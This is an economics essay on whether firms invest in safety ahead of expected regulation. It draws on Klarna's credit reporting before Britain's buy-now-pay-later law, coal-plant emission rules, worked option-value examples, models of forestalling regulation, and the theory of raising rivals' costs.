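# Do firms invest in safety before the regulation they expect?

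## What counts as investing in safety ahead of regulation?

A safety rule usually takes years to come into force. Governments propose it, consult on it, revise it and set a date, all in view of the companies it will bind. Some of these companies start spending on safety before they have to. Others wait, sell as much of the old product as they can while it is still legal, or lobby. Economists study these choices as "anticipation effects" and "self-regulation", and much of their evidence comes from pollution and banking. The companies that build the most capable AI systems face similar choices, because they have to decide what to spend on safety while legislatures are still deciding what to require.

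Klarna's reporting of customer debt in Britain illustrates most of the difficulties in deciding what counts as investing in safety ahead of regulation. On 1 June 2022 the Swedish company, which lets shoppers pay in interest-free instalments, began reporting its UK customers' payments to two credit reference agencies, the firms that keep records of who owes what. The law covering such loans came into force four years later, on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm note Wiggin's *Buy Now Pay Later* (2026). Klarna's UK head cited the coming law as a reason for the change, saying the company had taken to heart the advice of Christopher Woolard, who had reviewed the market for the regulator, to "not wait for regulations before making changes". But Klarna may also have had other motives. Retail Systems' *Klarna to begin reporting customer debt to UK credit agencies* (2022) reports that members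 of parliament were already pressing the industry over unaffordable debt, and that the same executive used the occasion to attack high-cost credit cards, which compete with Klarna.

To show that the expected law caused the reporting, we would have to know what Klarna would have done if nobody had proposed a law, which we can't observe. We can instead look for patterns that an expected law would produce and other explanations would not, but we need fairly exact definitions to do that.

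### Three definitions

Safety investment means the money and staff a firm commits, or the sales it forgoes, to lower the chance that its product or operations harm people. The harm can be financial as well as physical. Forgone sales count because they are often the largest cost. For example, a lender that turns away a borrower who could not repay gives up revenue to prevent financial harm.

Much of the spending around a new rule doesn't count as investing in safety. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) found that companies facing more pending US federal regulatory proposals had higher overhead costs and invested less in capital. The higher overheads may just be spending on lawyers. Announcements don't count as investment either. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), who study voluntary pollution programmes, cite earlier research suggesting that the greenhouse gas cuts American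 firms voluntarily reported may have been greenwash.

Expected regulation is a binding rule that is not yet in force but that firms think is likely. The period of expectation runs from the first serious proposal to the date by which firms must comply. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. Incumbents have old products and plants to alter, but they usually have more money than newcomers, so a rule that is a minor burden for an incumbent can keep a newcomer out of the market.

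### The life of a rule

A firm needs to know whether a rule will come, what it will require, when compliance will become mandatory and how strictly it will be enforced, but it learns these things at different times.

According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), US agencies list their planned rules in a public agenda twice a year. An agency may then publish an advance notice asking for information. Next, it publishes the proposed rule, usually with its full text, and the public generally has 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency can then drop the idea, propose a revised version, or publish a final rule. A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 if it is economically significant, and may set separate compliance dates. Congress can still void it. The agency then issues guidance and carries out inspections, and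 it sometimes rewrites the rule after seeing it in use.

Chang and colleagues traced nearly 43,000 proposed rules from 1995 onwards. Two-thirds became final, on average after 21 months, and agencies withdrew the rest after 41. A firm therefore faces roughly a one-in-three chance that a new proposal will be withdrawn, and that chance is probably higher if the proposal has been pending for a long time.

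The British instalment-loan law shows the same process from a lender's side. The dates come from Woolard (2021), in *Letter from Chris Woolard to Economic Secretary*, from the government's announcement, *Buy-now-pay-later products to be regulated* (2021), from Wiggin, and from the final rules in the FCA's *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026). (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, is Britain's financial regulator.)

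| Date | Step | What a lender could know |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | The FCA's board asks Woolard to review consumer credit | A rule is possible |
| February 2021 | The government announces that it will legislate | A rule is likely and will include affordability checks; no text, no date |
| Late 2024 | The government consults on its plan | Roughly which loans the law will cover |
| 14 July 2025 | The government makes the law | The start date |
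| 18 July to 26 September 2025 | The FCA consults on draft rules | The detailed duties, in draft |
| 11 February 2026 | The FCA publishes final rules | The exact duties |
| 15 July 2026 | The rules bind | Lending without permission is now a crime; the FCA's strictness in practice is still unknown |

FStech's *Government gives go-ahead for buy now, pay later regulation* records that Woolard hoped in early 2021 for a law within months rather than years. It took more than five years. The government had also planned to regulate businesses that sell in people's homes and arrange this kind of credit for their customers, but it exempted them in June 2025, a month before making the law. A door-to-door seller that had prepared early would have prepared for rules that didn't apply to it. But the FCA made only minor changes to the detailed duties between the draft and final text, so a lender that built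 its systems to the 2025 draft would have got nearly everything right.

Even after a rule is final, firms can be unsure whether the government will enforce it. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* examines a US limit on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, and infers from the plants' decisions what their owners believed about enforcement. The probability that owners assigned to enforcement fell to 43 percent.

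### Five responses

A firm that sees a rule coming has five broad courses open to it.

1. Prepare. The firm makes the safety investment early because it expects to need it once the rule applies. While a court challenge to a US clean-air rule was still undecided, the coal plants likelier to fall under it put in more of the expensive pollution controls, as Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, found.
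2. Forestall. The firm takes voluntary steps meant to make a binding rule less likely or weaker. In 1995 six Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their own controls on derivatives sales in order to head off legal restrictions, in a news report that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote.
3. Wait. The firm holds its money until it knows more. Many of the coal plants that had looked likely to escape the clean-air rule switched to expensive controls only after the court upheld it.
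4. Rush. The firm sells, buys or launches more of the old product before the stricter standard applies. Production of heavy trucks in the US and Canada rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before a diesel emissions deadline, by the estimate of Lam and Bausell (2007).
5. Lobby. The firm tries to change the rule itself. Banks lobbied against Basel III, the international capital standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, as Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, document.

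The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by postponing an unrecoverable cost until it knows whether a rule will come and what it will require. But waiting can also raise costs. Dorsey estimates that uncertainty over the clean-air rule added $386 million to the cost of complying with it. Rushing to act before a rule takes effect mostly shifts the timing of sales, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that truck sales slumped after the spike. Rushing is most profitable where the new rule exempts products or plants that existed before it, which lawyers call grandfathering. The British law, for example, leaves instalment loans unregulated if customers took them out before 15 July 2026. A firm can also lobby for a rule that will burden its competitors more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

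They also tend to write "preemption" where this list uses "forestalling". American lawyers use "preemption" for federal law overriding state law, so it is better to keep the two meanings separate.

Preparing for a rule and trying to forestall it are easy to confuse, since both involve spending before the law requires it. But early preparation is useful if the rule arrives, whereas forestalling is meant to prevent it. A firm that wants to forestall a rule should therefore favour visible, cheap steps and lose interest once the law looks certain. Firms lose interest for a similar reason in Maxwell and colleagues' model, where they may make no voluntary cuts if campaigners can organise so easily that placating them becomes too expensive. Klarna's reporting could fit either motive. If the aim was to forestall regulation, it did not win over the consumer group Which?, which welcomed the step but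 kept calling for regulation of the whole industry.

A firm can lobby over a proposed rule and also change its business so that the rule affects it less. The banks facing Basel III lobbied, and they also changed their accounts and business models so that less of the proposed rule would apply to them.

### Other reasons to spend early

Firms spend on safety for reasons unrelated to regulation they expect. Courts can hold them liable for injuries they cause. A scandal can reduce sales of everything a company makes, including products that never hurt anyone. Large customers may refuse to buy without certain safeguards, and insurers may charge more or decline to cover the risk. A firm may also hope that a good record of voluntary safety measures will lead to fewer inspections under existing rules. Sometimes the safer method also becomes cheaper than the alternative.

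Several of these can operate at once. US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues attribute the fall to the threat of regulation, which they measured by each state's per-capita membership in conservation groups. They found lower releases in states with higher membership, after allowing for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. But people who join conservation groups may also boycott companies and support lawsuits against them, so the same result would appear if firms feared customers and courts more than legislators.

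Innes and Sam (2008) criticise earlier work on voluntary pollution cuts for leaving out boycott threats, attempts to forestall regulation, and the effect of a firm's good behaviour on how strictly the government polices it. They also describe a dispute over 33/50, a voluntary federal programme to reduce toxic releases. One team credited the programme with significant cuts, but another argued that the effect disappears after controlling for changes over time that affected all firms. Vidovic and Khanna raise the possibility that pollution was going to fall anyway and firms signed up to take the credit.

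### Four tests

Four questions help to tell an expected rule apart from these other causes.

1. Timing: did spending rise when the rule became likelier?
2. Content: did the spending match what firms expected the rule to require?
3. Exposure: did the firms most exposed to the rule spend most?
4. Reversal: did spending fall when the threat receded?

The other causes should fail at least one of these tests. Fear of lawsuits should raise spending after a big verdict, whatever the legislature is doing. Cheaper technology should appeal even to firms the rule won't cover. But any one test can give the wrong answer when used alone.

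Timing is the most tempting evidence of anticipation and the least reliable. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied US states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish a defendant. The supply of doctors in those states began rising well before the caps. Doctors may have expected the caps, since newspapers discussed them years ahead. Or the states may have acted because of changes in the supply of doctors, or for reasons connected with those changes. Malani and Reif say that such a pattern is "not proof of anticipation" and that they have no test that cleanly separates the explanations. Their estimate of the caps' effect depends on the explanation chosen. It is 1.1 percent if one ignores anticipation and 1.5 to 2.6 percent if one allows for it. Severnini (2021) describes how a shared cause could arise, noting that landmark regulations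 often follow a long build-up of social pressure. That pressure could lead firms to act even without the law.

The timing test can also miss a real effect. If doctors in two states think a cap equally likely and only one state adopts it, they will behave the same way beforehand, and comparing the states will show no anticipation. Expecting a law may also increase the harm it is meant to prevent. Malani and Reif cite landowners who killed endangered species on their land because they expected a law against developing the animals' habitat. Klarna's case is difficult because the work began early. According to Finextra's *Klarna to report consumer BNPL use to credit referecing agencies*, the company had been working with the agencies for two years by the spring of 2022, so it started before the government's announcement and probably before Woolard's review.

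A match in content is better evidence, because lawsuits and worried customers rarely lead a firm to do exactly what a draft rule describes. But regulators also copy what firms already do. The FCA's *Credit Information Market Study* (2026), a set of proposals on credit reporting, suggests monthly reports because lenders already report monthly, and its list of required data broadly follows what they already send. A lender that had reported this way for years would seem to have anticipated the rule, even though the rule was based on existing practice. A mismatch can mislead too. The 2026 rules for instalment lenders require a creditworthiness check before each loan, but credit reporting is covered by the separate proposals, which would let a firm that reports to no agency continue not to. Klarna's reporting to credit agencies therefore looks like something the law never required. But in 2021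 Woolard had suggested that lenders join the credit agencies before the rules arrived, so a reasonable manager might well have expected reporting to become a duty. It is fairer to compare a firm's actions with what firms believed at the time would be required, and evidence of that usually has to come from consultation papers, company filings and the trade press.

Comparing firms by their exposure to a rule is difficult because the firms it will hit hardest often have the most dangerous products and the most to fear from courts and newspapers. Firms may also differ in how easily they can adapt, as Severnini points out, so the most exposed firm may spend little because it can't do much. The comparison is more reliable when chance makes a rule likelier for one firm than for a similar one. Dorsey used a court challenge that changed the odds of coverage by different amounts for different plants.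 Researchers also need to measure exposure before the rule is proposed, since firms can reduce it afterwards, as the banks did.

Reversal is the hardest of the four to explain by another cause, but chances to observe it are rare, because a rule has to look likely and then unlikely while everything else stays the same. Much safety investment also can't be undone. The owner of a power plant that has installed a scrubber to clean its smoke won't remove it when the rule becomes unlikely, so keeping the equipment is little evidence of why the owner bought it. New orders, safety staff and products held back from sale are better evidence, since a firm can change those within months. Even then, a drop in spending may only mean that the work is finished.

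## Why would a firm spend before it has to, and why might it wait?

Imagine that a company's product sometimes injures people. The government has proposed a rule that would make the company install a safety system, and will decide next year whether to adopt the rule. The company can install the system now for $10 million, or wait and, if the rule passes, install it in a hurry for $14 million. Money spent next year matters slightly less to the company than money spent today, so it multiplies next year's costs by 0.9, its discount factor. Having the system a year early is also worth $2 million, perhaps because the company will face fewer lawsuits.

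Installing now therefore costs 10 − 2 = 8. Waiting costs nothing if the rule fails and 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 if it passes, so the expected cost of waiting is 12.6p, where p is the probability that the rule passes. The company should install early only if 12.6p is more than 8, so p must be above about 0.63. Chang and colleagues found that two-thirds of proposed US federal rules become final, so a typical proposed rule is just likely enough to pass for this company to install early.

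The company's other motives change the threshold. Suppose it worries more about lawsuits, so that having the system early is worth 5. Installing now then costs 5, and the company will do it even at p = 0.5, when waiting costs 6.3. It would not have installed early if nobody had proposed a rule, or with only the milder worry about lawsuits. Both causes were necessary, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real one. The four tests can show that an expected rule made a difference, but not that it would have been enough by itself.

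### When nobody knows what the rule will require

Now suppose the company is no longer sure what to install, and the system it buys today has only an even chance of satisfying the final rule. If the rule passes and the system falls short, the company has to buy the right one in a hurry. The expected cost of installing now is then 8 + 6.3p, which is more than the 12.6p expected cost of waiting at every possible value of p. Even if the rule is certain to pass, installing early costs 14.3 and waiting costs 12.6.

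More generally, if q is the chance that the early system fits, the company should install it only if p × q is above 0.63. In this formula, doubt about the law's content weakens the case for installing early as much as equal doubt about its passage. But doubts about content can last much longer. British instalment lenders, for example, knew a law was likely more than four years before they saw its detailed duties in draft. For most of that time p was probably high and q was much harder to judge. Making a vague law more certain to pass may therefore not lead firms to prepare early.

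The result depends on some other assumptions, which the table changes one at a time.

| Case | Cost of installing now | Expected cost of waiting | Install early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is certain to fit | 8 | 12.6p | p is above 0.63 |
| Even chance of fitting; a misfit is useless | 8 + 6.3p | 12.6p | never |
| Even chance of fitting; adapting a misfit costs 5 | 8 + 2.25p | 12.6p | p is above 0.77 |
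| Certain to fit; a long compliance period means that installing later also costs 10 | 8 | 9p | p is above 0.89 |
| Certain to fit; the company can resell the system for 6 if the rule fails | 2.6 + 5.4p | 12.6p | p is above 0.36 |

Early preparation is still worthwhile if a firm can cheaply adapt an investment that doesn't fit the final rule. We should therefore expect firms to start with work that would be useful under almost any version of the rule, such as keeping records of accidents or hiring people who understand the hazard, and to buy specialised equipment last. A generous compliance period encourages firms to wait, because it removes the penalty for starting late.

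### What a firm gains by waiting

In the earlier case where the system is certain to fit, suppose p is 0.5. A company that had to commit today to an installation date would install now, at a cost of 8, rather than next year, at 12.6, because delay alone adds 4.6. But a company that waits can skip the installation if the rule fails. That saves 12.6 half the time, or 6.3 on average, which exceeds the 4.6 by 1.7. This 1.7 is the option value of waiting. It shrinks as the rule becomes more likely and reaches zero at the 0.63 threshold.

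The option to wait is valuable only because the company can't get its money back. When the company can resell the system, as in the last row of the table, the threshold falls to 0.36. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) cites Dixit and Pindyck (1994) for this idea, as economists usually do. It also describes a 2009 model by Bloom in which greater uncertainty widens the range of conditions where firms neither buy nor sell equipment.

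Dorsey found that the coal plants that held back on expensive controls during the court challenge to the clean-air rule also cut their pollution by less overall. The delay therefore led to dirtier air as well as a later rush to comply. But resolving uncertainty about a rule early does not always help the public. For the later limit on mercury and other toxic emissions, *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* estimates that early certainty would have raised generators' profits by $1.39 billion and the costs of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. At the upper end of that range, the harm to the public would have exceeded the companies' gain.

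A government that wants early investment can make waiting less attractive by narrowing the range of policies it might adopt. Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026), in *Providing Certainty*, show this with a subsidy. A firm can invest 6 in a project that earns it 1 in each of two periods, so without a subsidy it loses 4. The government can raise money cheaply in good times and at twice the cost in bad times, which are equally likely, and nobody yet knows which are coming. Its cheapest plan is to pay 8 in good times and nothing in bad times. The payment averages 4, which exactly covers the firm's loss if it invests at once. But the firm can earn 1.5 on average by waiting and investing only if times are good. If the government instead promises 5 in good times and 3 in bad times, the average is still 4, but waiting earns the firm no more than investing at once, so it has no reason to wait.

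The promise raises the government's expected cost from 4 to 5.5, because it has to pay out even when money is expensive. Committing early to a safety rule should involve a similar tradeoff. A regulator that fixes a rule's content early gives firms less reason to wait, but it also gives up the chance to improve the rule as it learns more. That loss may be large for a technology that changes quickly.

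### Cheap steps to head off the rule

Suppose the company can also take a voluntary step that costs 3 and cuts the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.2. Its expected cost is then 3 + 12.6 × 0.2 = 5.52, compared with 6.3 for waiting passively and 8 for installing the full system, so it takes the small step. Drug makers' price restraint in 1993, while American politicians were debating health reform, looks like a step of this kind.

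At these prices, the small step is worth taking if it lowers p by more than 0.24. If it works, p is then far below 0.63, the level at which the company would prepare, so the small step substitutes for the full investment and makes it less likely.

The best-known explanation of why a small step can make a rule less likely is a model by Maxwell and colleagues, which relies on political campaigns being expensive. In the first stage, the firms in an industry decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They can't undo the cut later, for example because they have built it into their plants. In the second stage, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. Organising is expensive because they have to learn how the pollution affects them, find each other and agree on what to demand. If they do organise, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much more the law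 will require. In the third stage, the firms produce and sell under the resulting requirements.

The firms decide what to offer by anticipating whether consumers would campaign for a law. Suppose a campaign would win consumers a law worth 10 but cost them 4 in time and money. They would be just as happy with a voluntary cut worth 6 and no campaign. The firms can offer slightly more than 6, avoiding the rest of the clean-up and their own lobbying costs. (These numbers are a simplification, since in the full model the voluntary cut also changes what a campaign would achieve.) If organising is so expensive that consumers would never campaign, the firms don't need to offer anything. As it gets cheaper, they have to offer more, up to the point where they may prefer to fight.

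In that model, consumers' costs are known and a campaign reliably changes the law. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, consider campaigns that might fail. An environmental group pays k to campaign for a law requiring a cut of 0.5, and the proposal passes with probability π. A cut of size z costs the industry z². If the industry has already made a voluntary cut V, campaigning gains the group π(0.5 − V) on average. The group won't campaign if this gain is no more than k, so the industry must cut at least V = 0.5 − k/π to prevent a campaign. If the industry does nothing, it expects to pay π × 0.25. With k = 0.05, these formulas give the following results.

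| Chance that a proposal passes | Voluntary cut that stops the campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0, since the group won't campaign | Nothing |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Makes the cut |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Takes its chances |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Makes the cut |

Voluntary action starts, stops and starts again as the threat grows. At 15 percent a small cut is enough to satisfy the group. At 50 percent the group wants nearly everything the law would give it, and the industry would rather gamble on the law failing. At 90 percent the gamble looks poor, and the industry does better by offering slightly less than the law would require. (All this is before any campaign begins.)

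This complicates the timing test, because firms may still have been responding to the prospect of a law even if their voluntary steps decline as it becomes likelier. Lyon and Maxwell also show that an industry may do more when it is unsure how much it costs a group to campaign, because it wants to satisfy even a group that can campaign cheaply. They suggest this may explain why American companies were voluntarily cutting greenhouse gases under President George W. Bush, who opposed mandatory cuts. For example, 28 large companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange had promised a 4 percent cut by 2006.

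### Did the threat of regulation reduce toxic releases?

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on the seventeen toxic chemicals whose releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. For each American state and year, they divided the weight of chemicals released by the value of goods shipped from the seven main polluting industries. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of residents per thousand who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, both environmental groups. A state with many members already has people who care about pollution and an organisation that can mobilise them. Because pollution may itself affect membership, the researchers replaced the actual figure with one predicted from characteristics such as education and voting.

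Each additional member per thousand residents was associated with releases that were 0.018 lower, on a measure that averaged 0.357. This difference of about 5 percent just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect is also small, because the average state had only 2.2 members per thousand, so one more is a large increase. At this rate, a 40 percent fall in releases would have required about eight more members per thousand. Differences in membership may help explain why some states were cleaner than others, but they can't explain most of the national decline.

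Most of the fall in toxic releases appears in the analysis as a trend common to all states, with releases per dollar of shipments falling each year by about 9 percent of the average level. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to a change in federal law, which required companies to report their toxic releases from 1987. The government first published the figures in June 1989. Campaigners no longer had to collect the information themselves, which made campaigns cheaper and increased the threat of regulation. The researchers point out that releases per dollar converged across almost all the states, and that only Montana failed to improve. They think organising there was still too difficult, and mention the state's long domination by a single copper company.

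The reporting law could have worked in other ways, though. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out, and that the companies with the largest losses later cut their releases more than their industry peers did. Their managers may have feared shareholders more than legislators. Since nobody collected the data before 1987, we also can't see whether releases were already falling.

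The evidence from the government's voluntary 33/50 programme is similarly ambiguous. Releases of the seventeen chemicals it covered fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22 percent for other reported chemicals. Firms may have seen the programme as a sign that those seventeen would be regulated, but it also gave participants good publicity. Overall, the study gives modest support on the exposure test and very little on the other three.

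### Do modest steps satisfy the people who want rules?

The toxics data concern whether the threat of regulation leads firms to act. To forestall regulation, their action must also reduce that threat, and experiments are a better way to examine whether it does. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told people about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much regulation they then wanted. The participants were voters, activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials.

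Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The result for activists is the most striking, because one might expect them to recognise a token effort, and because in the models they are the people firms need to satisfy. The result for officials also matters, since a company that convinces them may not have to convince anyone else.

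These are answers to hypothetical cases, and an activist who accepts a voluntary programme in a survey might still campaign after the next accident. But unlike the toxics study, the experiments show that the programmes themselves changed people's answers, because the researchers controlled what people learned about the companies. In the worked example, I assumed that a small step could cut p from 0.5 to 0.2. The experiments don't establish the size of that drop, but they make its direction believable.

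### When does the public lose?

Maxwell and colleagues argue that forestalling regulation can benefit the public as well as firms. Firms do it only if it is profitable, and consumers accept it only if campaigning for more would gain them nothing after the cost of the campaign. Acting first could still weaken consumers' position and let a firm offer less, but the researchers show that this does not happen as long as neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. In that case, each voluntary cut in pollution reduces the cuts the law later requires by less than its own size, so total pollution falls even if consumers still campaign. In *"Green" Firms Bearing Gifts*, an article in the magazine Regulation (2003), Lyon adds that citizens who have saved their political resources can use them later if the voluntary measures disappoint.

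Maxwell and colleagues therefore advise governments to be careful about funding consumer advocates. If the money makes campaigning too cheap, both sides may pay for a political battle they could have avoided.

In the worked example, the company's small step could leave the public less safe. It cuts the chance of the full safety system from 50 to 20 percent. Suppose the full system would prevent all of the injuries and the small step would prevent a fraction s of them. From next year on, the public can expect to avoid half of the injuries without the step and 0.2 + 0.8s of them with it. The public therefore ends up less safe unless the step is at least 37.5 percent as effective as the full system. The company might still take a less effective step, because it considers only what the step costs and how far it reduces p.

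In the formal model, consumers protect themselves by refusing any offer worth less to them than a campaign. This works only if they can tell what the offer is worth. A voluntary programme that sounds impressive but achieves little will satisfy people who can't inspect it. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) doubts that public anger at greenwashing would keep firms honest. After a survey experiment with 2,112 people, Kolcava concluded that short-run shifts in public support for regulation are unlikely to control what businesses do.

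The model also assumes that firms can't undo their pollution cuts. That is reasonable for a redesigned chemical plant, but not for a safety team, a published promise or a decision to hold back a product. A firm can abandon any of those once legislators have moved on, and the citizens who saved their resources may then find it hard to get the subject back on the agenda. The people who accept the firm's offer must also be the people at risk. Consumers in the model care about pollution because they suffer from it. If the victims would be foreigners, children or people not yet born, a bargain that satisfies today's customers may do nothing for them.

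Even where all of these conditions hold, "both sides gain" is a low standard. Maxwell and colleagues compare forestalling with the law that consumers could actually have won, which they show would itself be too weak. Consumers far outnumber firms, so each consumer is more tempted than each firm to leave the lobbying to others. Forestalling can move the outcome even further from the ideal and still leave consumers better off than a campaign would have. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay does more damage where the harm is severe or irreversible.

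Lyon argues in an article in *Regulation* that companies which expect the government to offer subsidies and voluntary programmes if a proposal fails have more reason to fight the proposal and less reason to regulate themselves. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxing energy. Industry resisted fiercely, and by June the administration had given up. Later that year it proposed subsidies and voluntary programmes instead, including $200 million a year to encourage energy efficiency.

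### Free riders and frontrunners

The calculations above treat an industry as one company. Suppose instead that it has ten identical firms, and each firm's voluntary step costs it 3 and lowers the probability of the rule by 0.03. If all ten act, p falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and each firm is better off by 0.78, as before. But a firm's own step saves it only 0.03 × 12.6 = 0.38, which is less than the 3 it spends. Each firm therefore prefers to leave the step to the other nine, and none of them acts.

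Maxwell and colleagues find a milder version of this problem. Firms acting separately can still prevent a rule when the necessary pollution cuts are small and each firm knows that its own contribution will determine whether the rule is avoided, but they succeed in fewer cases than firms that coordinate. For this reason, the researchers think competition authorities should let companies agree on pollution limits. Yet they also cite Arora and Cason (1995), who found that voluntary cuts were more likely in industries with many competing firms. Having more firms makes free riding worse, but it can also change how strict a law would be, and so how much the firms need to do to avoid it.

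The chemical industry dealt with free riding through its trade association. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey showed that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco companies. The association required every member to adopt safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care. A former president of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate". Given what Malhotra and colleagues found about industry-wide programmes, universal membership probably helped the industry politically. The programme also gave companies a reason to do no more than it required. Union Carbide itself used it to justify refusing stricter practices, according to a report that Maxwell and colleagues cite.

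Firms that can't hold each other to a voluntary safety standard may want the government to set a mandatory one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) contains a model in which one developer builds an AI system and another adapts it. Each would be better off if both invested more in safety, but neither can rely on the other to do so. A legal minimum can solve this free-rider problem, and in some versions of the model it raises both developers' profits as well as the system's safety. Developers in that position have a reason to ask for a rule they might otherwise have tried to forestall.

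Some firms want a rule because it would hold back their competitors. In *Frontrunners and Laggards*, Urpelainen (2011) models a regulator that wants to do what is best for society but doesn't know how much compliance will cost. If a firm that can comply cheaply installs the cleaner technology early, the regulator gets a better estimate of the cost and can be confident that at least one company will keep producing under the rule. The regulator then adopts the rule, which makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market. DuPont may be an example. It was ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making CFCs, and two years later governments agreed to ban them completely.

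A firm that expects to gain from the burden a rule puts on its competitors spends early to make the rule more likely, rather than to forestall it. Spending early may also settle what the rule requires, because a regulator that has watched one system work is likely to write a rule that the system satisfies. In the worked example, installing the system costs 8 and waiting at p = 0.5 costs 6.3, so the company should install early if it expects to gain more than 1.7 from the burden on its competitors.

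The regulator does learn something from this, so Urpelainen does not think the public always loses. But the regulator is learning from an unusual firm, because in the model only companies with low costs install the technology. Urpelainen offers this as an explanation for why regulations so often turn out cheaper than officials forecast. A regulator that took the frontrunner's costs as typical could easily set a standard that the laggards can't afford to meet, and the frontrunner would have no reason to correct the mistake.

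## When does an established firm gain from stricter rules?

A frontrunner that helps to set a strict standard has to meet it too. It gains only if the burden on its competitors lets it raise its prices or sales enough to cover its own costs of complying.

Suppose a safety rule costs every firm in a market 60 a year, whatever its size, because each has to run the same testing programme. The incumbent sells 100 units a year and a small rival sells 20, so the rule costs the incumbent 0.6 a unit and the rival 3. If the rival gives up and leaves, the price will probably rise. A rise of 1 brings the incumbent an extra 100, which leaves it 40 better off after paying for the programme. A rise of 0.5 brings in only 50, and the incumbent loses 10. It gains whenever the price rise multiplied by its own output exceeds its own added cost. (This assumes that it goes on selling 100 units. If it also picks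 up some of the rival's customers, it does a little better.)

If legislators exempt small firms, the rival stays in the market, the price doesn't change, and the incumbent gets nothing for the 60 it paid. The table adds two cases in which the incumbent's own costs are different.

| Case | Price rise | Extra revenue | Own added cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival leaves | 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
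| Rival leaves, smaller price rise | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Small firms exempt, rival stays | 0 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Incumbent already runs the programme, rival leaves | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| National rule replaces state rules that cost the incumbent 90, rival stays | 0 | 0 | −30 | 30 |

In the last case, the rule does not harm the rival, and the incumbent would support it even if it had no competitors.

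### When the rival stays in the market

The phrase "raising rivals' costs" comes from the title of Salop and Scheffman's 1983 paper on competition law. Courts at the time worried about predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors go bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that raising competitors' costs is a safer strategy. The large firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it can profit even if no competitor leaves the market, because a rival with higher costs cuts its output straight away. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

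Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The strategy pays if it raises the price the dominant firm can get for its original output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. How far the price rises depends on the market. For small changes, their model implies

price rise = increase in rivals' cost per unit × 1 / (1 + d / (s × f)),

where d measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, s measures how sharply rivals expand when it rises, and f is the rivals' share of the market. Suppose the rule adds 3 to the cost of each unit the rival makes and 0.6 to the incumbent's, with f at one-sixth as before and s at 1. If d is 0.5, the price rises by 0.75 and the incumbent gains 15. If d is 1, the price rises by only 0.43 and it loses 17. So the strategy works best on buyers who have nowhere else to go. It also works less well for a firm that already has nearly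 the whole market, because its rivals are then too small to move the price much.

This argument holds only if the rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the rival. A flat cost of 60 a year doesn't do that, so a rival that stays has no reason to charge more, and the incumbent gains only if a competitor leaves or a newcomer decides not to enter. Many safety costs are closer to this flat kind. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output.

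### Why would a government supply such a rule?

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. An industry with political power gains more from control over who may enter than from cash, because newcomers would arrive to share the cash. Stigler noted that the American airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also found that states in the early 1930s tended to set higher weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were long and trucks were less of a threat to the railways.

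The claim is too sweeping as a general law, and an essay in ProMarket lists it first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman defends a narrower version, in which a rule can make people safer on balance and still harm competition. He gives two examples. Large companies can more easily bear the costs of proving that new drugs are safe and effective, and the costs of the 2010 US banking reforms led many small banks to leave the market.

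Stigler also found that large firms often don't get the rule they want, because small firms have much more influence in a legislature than in a market. When the US government shared out the right to import cheap foreign oil, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent. If small firms can usually win favours like this, an incumbent that asks for a strict rule risks ending up in the third row of the table, where it bears the full cost and gets no price rise.

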